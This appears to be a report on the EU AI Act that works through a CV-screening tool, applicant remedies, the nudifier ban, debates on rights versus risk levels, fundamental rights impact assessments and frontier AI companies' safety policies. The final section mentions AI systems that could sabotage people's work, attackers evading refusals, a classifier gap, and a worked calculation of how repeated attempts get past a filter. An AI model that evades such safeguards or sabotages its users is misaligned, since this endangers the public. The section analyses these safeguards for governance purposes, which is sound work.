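In the Commission's recruitment examples, a developer can use the exemption for a tool that confirms a lawyer's bar membership in an official register, schedules interviews, or checks anonymised records of past hiring for bias. The exemption does not cover a tool that ranks applicants, scores their answers in an online test, or produces a "high risk" label from a background check.

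Two of the examples are very similar. A tool that sorts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, but a tool that produces a shortlist from a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, is high-risk. A developer that adds a "best matches" button to the first product has probably moved it into the high-risk tier. The Commission calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the exemption condition for preparatory tasks, though a developer needs to meet only one of the conditions.

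A developer also cannot avoid the duties by dividing a product into exempt pieces. Under the draft guidelines, components that together influence a decision about a person, including AI agents that work together, count as one system.

The developer makes this assessment without asking a regulator first. It has to write down its reasons before it sells the product, show them to an authority on request, and register the product in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

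### Screening job applications

Suppose a company sells employers a system that reads 1,000 applications, gives each applicant a score and shows the recruiter the best 100.

A tool that scores job applicants is high-risk because Annex III, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications". It stays in that tier even if a recruiter reviews the scores and can disagree with them. The exemption for Annex III systems is also unavailable, because scoring people's suitability for a job is profiling.

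The developer must then set up risk management under Article 9. It might find that the system could give lower scores to women who took time off to raise children, or misread a CV that a disabled applicant has laid out unusually. Employers might also foreseeably misuse the system by rejecting the other 900 people without looking at their applications. If some customers recruit apprentices, the developer must also consider the effect on applicants under 18. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information, so an employer's own prejudice against women is largely outside it.

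The developer must define metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. Suppose it uses 1,000 old applications, 500 from men and 500 from women, and the two groups were equally qualified overall. It decides that the selection rate for women must be at least 80% of the rate for men. The 80% figure is a rule of thumb that American regulators have long used, and it does not appear in the AI Act.

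In the first test, the system picks 60 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 12% and 8%, so the ratio is 67% and the system fails. After finding that the system penalises gaps in employment, the developer removes this feature. In the second test, the system picks 55 men and 45 women, and passes with a ratio of 82%. The same system would have failed if the developer had chosen a 90% threshold.

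If the remaining gap is real, about five women lost places they would have had under equal selection rates, and nobody can tell which five. But a system that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least this large by chance in about three tests out of ten. The developer would need around 3,500 test applications for a gap of two percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The developer has to decide whether to pay for more tests, change the system again, or record that the residual risk is acceptable.

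Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must also examine the data for bias. Hiring records are a doubtful source because a model trained on them learns the employer's past preferences.

Testing for some kinds of bias requires sensitive data. The developer can compare men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but data on ethnic origin and disability fall under its stricter Article 9. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendments added to replace and widen an earlier provision, lets a developer process such data if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. The developer must also pseudonymise the sensitive data where possible, keep them from other companies and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The conditions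 do not include the applicant's consent, so the law permits a use that she might have refused.

The developer has to write technical documentation that lets an authority check its work, and the system has to keep logs. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the documentation. The developer also has to give the employer instructions that explain how accurate the system is and where it is likely to fail.

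Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. If the recruiter's screen shows only the 100 highest-scoring applicants, she cannot overrule the rejection of number 101, so the developer should at least let her open the other 900 applications and see why they scored lower.

Before selling the system, the developer carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that it has met all these requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the adopted text of the amendments. The developer signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system.

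After the sale, the developer must collect information about how the system performs and correct any faults. Under the Act, a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, as well as a death or serious injury. So if the developer learns that its system has caused unlawful discrimination, it normally has 15 days to report this to the authorities. The employer has its own duties, such as telling applicants that it uses the system. A public employer must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

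A developer that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The duties are demanding, but they don't require the developer to get an applicant's permission before scoring her.

### What a rejected applicant can do

Article 86 gives the applicant a right against the employer rather than the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies if the employer based its decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision. She might learn that she came 140th and that the recruiter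 never opened her application.

The Commission's original proposal for the Act did not include the right to explanation in Article 86, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out. AlgoSoc also questions how much the right adds if the GDPR already grants one, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not. Article 86 probably matters most when a recruiter sees a score but makes the final decision herself, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern decisions that software makes alone. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. An explanation that gives only "overall fit" as the reason would not help a rejected candidate do that.

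She can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain, including people the system never affected. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the complainant has no right to a particular result. If the developer also made the general-purpose model inside the system, the complaint may belong with the Commission's AI Office. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, people cannot use that office's complaint forms for breaches of other laws.

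*What are the rights provided by the AI Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls these rights limited compared with those in other EU laws such as the GDPR. The lawmakers' explanation, in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that EU and national law already offer effective remedies. An applicant who wants compensation must therefore bring her own case under discrimination law, and the developer's test results could be useful evidence if she managed to obtain them.

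### The 2026 delay

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

According to the adopted text, technical standards, other specifications and official guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly. A developer that follows harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply. Without those standards, the company with the screening system has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data are, and can't be sure that an authority will agree.

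Negotiations on this part of the Digital Omnibus collapsed in late April over industrial products that already have their own safety rules, but Parliament and the Council reached a deal in early May (Koever, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). The deal moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own regulation, which BEUC said would weaken consumer protection. Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release, 2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

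The postponement will have effects after December 2027, because the Act generally does not cover high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. If the screening company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without doing any of the work described above until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

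Articles 85 and 86 were not postponed. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply yet. A job applicant probably cannot use Article 86 until December 2027, and perhaps not even then if the employer bought an older system.

### The ban on sexual images made without consent

The law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned "nudifiers", tools that make sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent. At the beginning of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, made millions of such images. According to Koever, this took only a few days and made a ban a central aim of the negotiations. Parliament voted for one in March. The adopted text refers to the widespread use of AI to make intimate images without consent and describes the results as sexual violence, in particular against women.

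Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit conduct by that person. The ban does not apply if the person has consented, but the consent must be explicit, unambiguous, informed, specific and freely given. The wording follows the GDPR's conditions for consent. The person must agree to the particular image or alteration, so a woman who posts a holiday photograph has not consented to its being altered to show her undressed.

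A separate point bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies regardless of consent, so it is what Calabresi and Melamed call a rule of inalienability. The only exception is for people who have a legal defence, such as police gathering evidence or testers checking whether a system complies.

Both bans apply to a developer if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. They also apply if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks either ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

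A developer that builds a tool for making explicit images of real people must therefore follow a permission rule. It may offer the tool to adults who want pictures of themselves, but it needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of everyone depicted. A filter that stops 99% of images made without consent would not be a substitute for collecting and proving that consent.

A general image generator is subject to a risk rule. The recitals suggest measures to prevent images that undress real people without their consent, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. If users make 20,000 attempts a month to undress real people and the safeguards block 99% of them,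 the developer may have complied even though the other 200 attempts produce images of people who never agreed.

That wording is weaker than the article's, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" them. Recitals do not bind courts, and neither passage sets a numerical limit, so a developer that lets 200 images through cannot yet be sure whether it complies. It must, however, respond to reports. The NO FAKES Act, by contrast, would protect the developer of a general tool even after a victim complained.

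According to Koever, experts had long asked for a definition based on consent. The ban shifts attention from the people who make the images to the companies that supply the tools. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance fears that limiting the ban to "identifiable" people will create loopholes. The recitals partly address this concern, since a depiction can count even if it does not fully match the person's real appearance. The ban does not cover cartoonish images.

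The permission rule is the only prohibition in Article 5 that depends on whether the affected person agrees. An employee, for example, cannot make emotion recognition at work lawful by consenting to it. The permission rule gives the person depicted less than a right of publicity would, because Article 5 gives her no claim for damages. She can refuse permission and complain to an authority, which can impose the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For compensation, she needs national laws on privacy, dignity or the use of her image, which the amendments leave in place.

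If a service clones a singer's voice and a user makes a love song with it, Article 50 requires the developer to mark the file as artificial, but the AI Act does not require anyone to ask her permission. If the user makes a realistic recording of her having sex, the recording is lawful only with her explicit consent.

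## Can harm to a fundamental right be measured as a level of risk?

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights to an acceptable level, as they would the risk of injury. Engineers can count injuries, but there is no agreed way to count losses of privacy or dignity. Some critics also think trying to measure such losses is wrong in principle.

### The case against risk levels for rights

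Access Now, a digital rights organisation, raised this objection in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published a few months before the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The paper starts from the premise that everyone has fundamental rights, which others must respect whatever the level of risk. A job applicant, for example, has a right not to be discriminated against even when discrimination is unlikely.

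Critics also object that under a risk-based law, companies weigh risks to their own operations against other people's rights, so a large enough business interest could outweigh a duty to protect those rights. Access Now holds that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". The final objection is that the company makes this comparison itself, and has a reason to play down the risk because it wants to sell the product. If all of this is right, a risk-based law cannot protect rights adequately, however carefully lawmakers draft it.

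Access Now adds that some systems are incompatible with human rights even if they work well. Automated gender recognition, which guesses a person's gender from facial or other characteristics, systematically misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people. A developer could reduce the error rate, but the system would still assign a gender to people who never asked for one. Access Now and 61 other organisations therefore asked for bans. The Act bans some practices, including most live facial recognition by police in public places, but its ban on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data covers race, religion and sexual orientation, not gender.

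After lawmakers had settled the Act's text, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) argued in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the Act departs from the GDPR's rights-based approach and therefore protects human rights less effectively. They expect other countries to copy the Act. Leufer works for Access Now and Hidvegi used to lead its work on AI, so their article develops the organisation's position and is not independent support for it.

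*The EU's AI Act at a Crossroads for Rights* (Tasioulas and Green, 2023) shows how protection based on a list of risky uses can fail, with the example of a family doctor who uses AI to decide which patients get appointments first. Even if the system put women or ethnic minorities at the back of the queue, it would fall outside the draft Act's high-risk list, which mentioned only emergency care. The adopted list has the same gap. The patients would keep their rights and could sue under discrimination law, but the Act would not have required the developer to check for bias before selling the tool, and the patients might have no test results or logs to use as evidence.

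Access Now proposed that anyone who wants to develop or use AI should first show, through a human rights impact assessment, that the system does not violate human rights. A risk assessment could then help decide what follows. Its disagreement with the Act is therefore partly about which assessment should come first and who has the burden of proof.

### The judgments inside a score

Orwat and colleagues describe the moral and political choices that go into a risk score, which looks like a measurement. They wrote about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, but the adopted version still leaves many of these choices to developers and standards bodies.

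Suppose a system screens 1,000 job applications, half from men and half from women, for a shortlist of 100. In this example, 200 of the men and 100 of the women meet the job's requirements, and the system shortlists only people who do. If the developer wants equal selection rates, the system picks 50 men and 50 women, which gives a qualified woman a 50% chance of being shortlisted and a qualified man a 25% chance. If the developer wants all qualified people to have the same chance, the system picks about 67 men and 33 women, and women are selected at about half the rate of men, so the system cannot meet both standards. The developer also has to decide whether to trust its figures on who is qualified, since past discrimination may explain why fewer women have the required experience.

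Which kind of error is worse depends on the setting. A hospital would usually rather raise a false alarm than miss an illness, while a criminal court would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Technical measures of privacy are narrow because they mostly measure anonymity. Data protection also exists so that people can discuss politics without fear of surveillance, and an anonymity score does not measure whether they can.

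Orwat and colleagues also object to the scale itself, because a percentage suggests that people can lose part of a right. They point out that regulators can base a limit for a toxic substance on studies of the dose at which workers fall ill. By contrast, research can show what causes a system to discriminate but cannot establish how much discrimination is acceptable. Vargas and De Gregorio likewise see risk regulation across EU digital policy relying more on constitutional values and less on scientific evidence.

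Some complaints are not about the size of an error. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish case in which a tribunal criticised a lender for judging a credit applicant on statistics about other people. A more accurate score would not have resolved that criticism, because it would still have relied on such statistics.

Kaminski adds that regulators who work with measurable risks tend to overlook harms that are hard to count, and that the people they overlook often belong to marginalised groups. The lighter forms of risk regulation often leave injured people without compensation. They also lack the feedback from lawsuits, which may reveal dangers nobody predicted. The AI Act provides some of this feedback through monitoring and incident reports, but the information comes from the developer.

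### Rights that already allow weighing

One reply to Access Now is that European courts already weigh rights against other interests. The Charter allows proportionate limits on most of the rights it contains, and the freedom to conduct a business is itself a Charter right (Article 16). So the claim that companies' interests can never be weighed against rights holds for only a few rights in EU law. For example, human dignity is inviolable under the Charter, and no benefit can justify torture.

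But a proportionality test is different from adding up costs and benefits. Suppose a city wants to find benefit fraud by scoring every recipient on their household's electricity use. It expects to save €2 million a year and values the intrusion at €500,000, so it calculates that the plan is worthwhile. A court would ask whether a law authorises the scoring, whether the aim is legitimate, whether the scoring actually detects fraud, and whether a less intrusive method would work as well. If checking documents in suspicious cases would catch the same fraud, the plan fails, however much it saves. Even if there were no alternative, the court would ask whether the scoring respects the essence of the right to privacy and, finally, whether the gain justifies the intrusion, which is the only question that resembles the city's calculation.

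It also matters who weighs rights against other interests. According to Orwat and colleagues, legislatures and the highest courts normally do this, and they look for a public interest or a pressing social need. A developer that sets an acceptable error rate weighs other people's rights against its own profit. The AI Act allows this, as does the earlier GDPR, which lets companies apply its legitimate-interests test to themselves, subject to later review.

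Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) argue in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* that, because the EU passed the Act under its powers over data protection and the internal market, rights other than privacy may count only as reasons for restricting the free movement of AI products. Any such restriction has to be proportionate, so on this reading whoever protects a right would have to justify doing so, whereas in an ordinary rights case the burden is on whoever interferes with the right.

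### A two-step method

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, published in August 2026, offers a way to combine rights and risk. The assessor first weighs the harm a system could do to people's rights against the system's purpose. The result is the risk the system would pose if no law addressed it.

In the second step, the assessor weighs how much each possible rule would reduce risk against the burden it would place on developers, deployers and regulators. Lawmakers can ban the system, impose the high-risk duties or leave it alone. They should choose the lightest option that leaves an acceptable level of risk.

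The article applies this to emotion recognition at work, which the Act bans except for medical or safety reasons. Suppose one employer wants to use it to rate staff performance, and another wants to use it to spot panic among operators in a chemical plant's control room. The table shows how both uses would score under the method, with invented points because the article gives none.

| | Rating performance | Spotting panic |
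|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to rights without rules | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit of the purpose | 10 | 60 |
| Remaining risk without rules | 90 | 40 |
| Remaining risk if high-risk duties remove 30 points of harm | 60 | 10 |
| Acceptable level | 20 | 20 |
| Result | Ban | High-risk duties |

If the duties place a 5-point burden on everyone involved, they are worth imposing in the control room because they remove 30 points of risk. A ban would also remove the risk but would sacrifice the safety benefit. For performance ratings, even the full set of duties leaves too much risk.

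The result depends on the points assigned. If the benefit of spotting panic were 45 instead of 60, the risk remaining under the high-risk duties would be 25, and the recommendation would be a ban. According to the article, the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk either.

To replace the imaginary points with real figures, an assessor would have to decide how to measure probability and severity. Probability depends on which event the assessor chooses. If a chatbot harms a user in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, any one conversation is quite safe. But over 1 million conversations a year, about ten will cause harm, and at least one almost certainly will.

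A developer could also get a low estimate by testing too little. If it checks 100 decisions and finds no discrimination, it might report a probability of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level.

The severity of harm to fundamental rights has no common unit. Courts assign a monetary value to some interferences with rights, as when an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Damage to freedom of expression or democracy is much harder to value in money. The article therefore suggests ranking harms from less to more severe, as courts in effect do when they decide that one right outweighs another.

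The simplest way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them, but this can make a rare, grave harm look minor. A harm of severity 1,000 with a probability of 0.1% scores 1, while a harm of severity 2 that is certain to happen scores 2. The article argues that the Act puts severity first. Lawmakers chose uses for the high-risk list that could seriously interfere with rights, and probability matters mainly afterwards, for instance when a developer claims that a listed system poses no significant risk.

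Putting severity first gives rights-based critics part of what they want, because lawmakers can ban a grave interference with a right without calculating how likely it is. But it works badly for small harms that accumulate. If each post on a social network slightly worsens a user's mental health, no single post counts as severe, even if the total effect is serious.

The article's conclusion supports Access Now's concern about companies doing the weighing. If developers and deployers choose the method, they can choose definitions that put their products in a lower tier, which the article calls "risk hacking". It recommends requiring estimates of probability under several definitions. That would make manipulation harder, but a regulator would still have to decide which estimate counts.

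### Risk management in the language of rights

In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025), of Emory University in the United States, argue that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act is meaningfully rights-based, whereas Access Now sees the GDPR as a law about rights and regrets that the AI Act is different. In Mei and Sag's view, EU lawmakers use rights as "rhetorical cover" for managing risks and keeping institutions stable, a priority they trace to Europe's long history of balancing rival states.

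Mei and Sag are answering scholars such as Anu Bradford, who describe EU technology law as driven by fundamental rights. That description suggests that countries with other approaches care less about rights. Mei and Sag want supporters of EU rules to justify those rules with evidence, but they do not claim that the American approach is better.

They compare EU and US law on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation. Data privacy is probably the hardest test for their thesis, because the GDPR is the law its admirers most often call rights-based. Some of the GDPR does fit the thesis. If a developer's interests pass a balancing test, it can train a model on people's data without asking them, and several of the developer's other duties increase with the risk. Orwat and colleagues also see a contradiction between the balancing test and the idea that people control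 their own data.

Other parts of the GDPR do not fit a risk-based approach. A company needs a legal basis even for harmless processing, and a person can request a copy of her data without showing that she is at risk. Access Now quotes a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that people's rights "should be respected regardless of the level of the risks" from the processing. The €400 award is also hard to explain as risk management, since the court was compensating one person for one unlawful transfer.

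Mei and Sag could answer that lawmakers granted these rights for the sake of stability. Even if they did, a developer that ignores a request for access breaks the law. Mei and Sag's thesis is more convincing about the AI Act's high-risk rules, which may entitle a rejected job applicant to an explanation but not to a new decision or compensation. By contrast, Pavlidis (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* that the Act puts fundamental rights at the center of a risk-based framework. These views are closer than they seem, because a law can aim to protect rights and still give developers only risk-management tools.

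### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to what Access Now proposed. It requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Mantelero (2024) explains in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that the European Parliament added this duty to the Commission's proposal.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except when they use AI in critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. From 2 December 2027, when the duty begins to apply, a city council that screens job applicants with AI will need an assessment,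 but a supermarket chain using the same software will not.

The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people whom this is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account the developer's information;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

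The council might write that it will use the system four times a year to shortlist applicants, and that the system selected women at a lower rate in the developer's tests. It might add that a recruiter will read a sample of the low-scoring applications, and that rejected applicants can ask for a second look. The council then has to notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it does not need the authority's approval. Article 27 does not specify how much risk to a right is too much. Access Now had wanted independent experts and regulators to assess every kind of AI system, in the public and private sectors.

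The European Commission has drafted a questionnaire to help deployers prepare the assessment and has asked for comments on it (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will submit the completed form to the authority, so it has to cover the six items above.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and provides a questionnaire, mainly for public authorities. APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority, offers deployers a free program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

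The Commission's method for EU-funded researchers uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). It has no numerical scores, and researchers do not average results across rights. This advice is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations (Mantelero, 2026, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*).

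Averaging the ratings for different rights could hide a serious problem. Suppose the council rates the effect of its screening system as very high for non-discrimination but low for privacy, freedom of expression and education. If it scored the levels from 1 to 4, the average would be 1.75, below "medium". Rating each right separately answers part of the objection from Orwat and colleagues, because a good result for one right cannot cancel a bad result for another. But the council still has to decide what counts as "high".

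Few organisations have experience with such a broad assessment. Lewis and colleagues point out that existing impact assessments usually cover one right or a group of related rights, such as data protection or gender equality. They count 17 rights named in Recital 48 of the Act, and think the Act could affect many others.

The duty falls on deployers partly because they know the circumstances. The developer of the screening system does not know how many people will apply to the council, whether its recruiters read low-scoring applications, or where rejected applicants can complain. Developers also have to consider fundamental rights under Article 9, but for the product's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, not for each customer.

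According to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, developers have the same duties throughout the EU so that AI products can circulate freely. Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, and national authorities may require stricter scrutiny before these bodies use a system.

A developer that sells to public bodies still has work to do, because its customers have to take account of the information it supplies and can rely on an assessment it has already made. If it sells the screening system to councils in several countries, it should expect them to request bias tests and error rates, and councils in some countries may ask for more than others.

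## What do AI companies' own safety policies commit them to?

The AI Act leaves much of the judgement about acceptable risk to developers, and the largest AI companies were already making that judgement under their own policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, now lists twelve companies with such a policy.

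These policies deal with disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The policies do not protect a singer whose voice someone has cloned or an applicant whom software has rejected unfairly.

### The common mechanism

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow the same steps:

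1. The company names a danger, such as biological weapons.
2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.
3. It tests its models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
4. If a model has, the company adds safeguards against misuse and theft.
5. Senior staff decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all name biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research, as risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind add cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind adds large-scale manipulation. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the work of people who rely on them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's latest assessment, TheZvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main list.

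The thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than how much harm it causes, because there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to measure that harm. The developer of a recruitment system can test it for sex discrimination by running 1,000 old applications through it and comparing the results for men and women, but a developer worried about biological weapons can only test whether the model would be useful to someone making one, then estimate the harm that could result.

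The policies differ most on what counts as safe enough and who decides.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Test for going ahead | Benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Residual risk is at "an acceptable level" |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO, or someone the CEO designates | "The appropriate governance function" |
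| If rivals have weaker safeguards | May count this in its favour, with approval from its board and trust | May lower its own, on three conditions | May count this when judging its own risk |

None of the companies attaches a number to its test. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI generally does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

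Google DeepMind doesn't name the people who accept the risk, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls its one-paragraph governance section thin. OpenAI is clearer. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations and the CEO decides, though the CEO can also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. At all three companies, the people who accept the risk work for the company that profits from the release. Access Now objected to leaving risk assessment to developers for this reason.

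### A biological weapon under OpenAI's framework

If OpenAI trains a general-purpose model that might help someone make a biological weapon, it starts with tests, because biology is already one of its tracked categories. Attackers will try to get around the model's refusals, so the company tests a version that hardly ever refuses. The test questions cover the whole process from the idea for a weapon to its release, including solving laboratory problems.

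OpenAI first runs automated tests. It decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. It can then order slower studies, such as interviews with experts or laboratory experiments. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

The framework has two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond what tools available in 2021 would have provided. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or if it could make a known or new threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

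If the advisory group finds that the model is High, OpenAI must protect the model's weights from theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. It can argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring will catch people who get past the refusals, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what score the safeguard must reach.

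A hypothetical example shows why one safeguard is seldom enough. Suppose ten of the model's 100 million users seriously want a weapon. A filter has a 99% chance of blocking each dangerous request, independently of the others. Someone who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. If monitoring closes each account after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10%, so on average about one of the ten people gets an answer.

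A person who gets one answer is still a long way from having a weapon. If one in every 1,000 people who get an answer went on to carry out an attack that killed 10,000, the expected number of deaths would be about 87 without the account closures and about 10 with them. The figure of 10 reflects roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, so by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies.

OpenAI can't determine from the framework whether that is low enough. The advisory group would have to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the CEO would accept or reject its advice. In practice, the group and the CEO would also lack most of the figures, since no company knows how many of its users want a weapon.

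If the model were Critical, OpenAI would have a much more exact instruction, which is to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The halt has no minimum length, because it depends on when OpenAI finishes writing its own standard. The company has a similar rule for cyberattacks and came close to triggering it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a model called Astra. By October, people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra.

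Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months and led Anthropic to raise its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low". An assessment made during those months would have overstated the company's protection.

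### Why nobody can give permission

An epidemic could harm anyone, including children and people who have never used an AI product. Under a property rule, the developer would need consent from all 8 billion people, and one refusal would keep the model off the market, which is the kind of stalemate Hansson described.

Nobody can consent on the victims' behalf either. A parent can, within limits, license a child's voice because the agreement can serve the child, but no parent or government has the authority to let a terrorist infect people. A disease would also spread to countries whose governments had not been consulted.

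Compensation works little better. At the €10 million per life used earlier, an attack that killed 10,000 people would create a debt of €100 billion, none of which the dead could receive. A person who believes in a right not to be put at risk can still object to the release, but the developer has no one to negotiate with and can only make the attack less likely or less deadly.

The policies do use permission, but in a different role. OpenAI's "trust-based access" and Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users let a vetted vaccine researcher, for example, ask questions that a filter would normally block. The company gives this permission to the user, and it protects the public only to the extent that the company has chosen its users well.

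### Competitors with weaker safeguards

A safeguard does less good if an attacker can simply use another company's model. All three policies allow for this, though with different conditions.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If the other developer's filter stopped half of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 99%, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 51%. The main constraint is therefore the limit on overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that limit.

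Google DeepMind treats other companies' models as one factor in its ordinary risk assessment. If a rival's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, the company reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. It can also accept the level of security that others apply to similar models. Its framework does not require the company to announce when this reasoning changes the result.

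Anthropic may argue that its models add little to a risk that other developers already create. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public.

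The reasoning makes sense for risks, because the total danger is what matters to the public. But if each company excuses itself by pointing to the others, the total may be high while each company's addition looks small. The same reasoning would make no sense for rights, since a company that clones a singer's voice without permission wrongs her even if nine others have already done so.

### What the companies have changed

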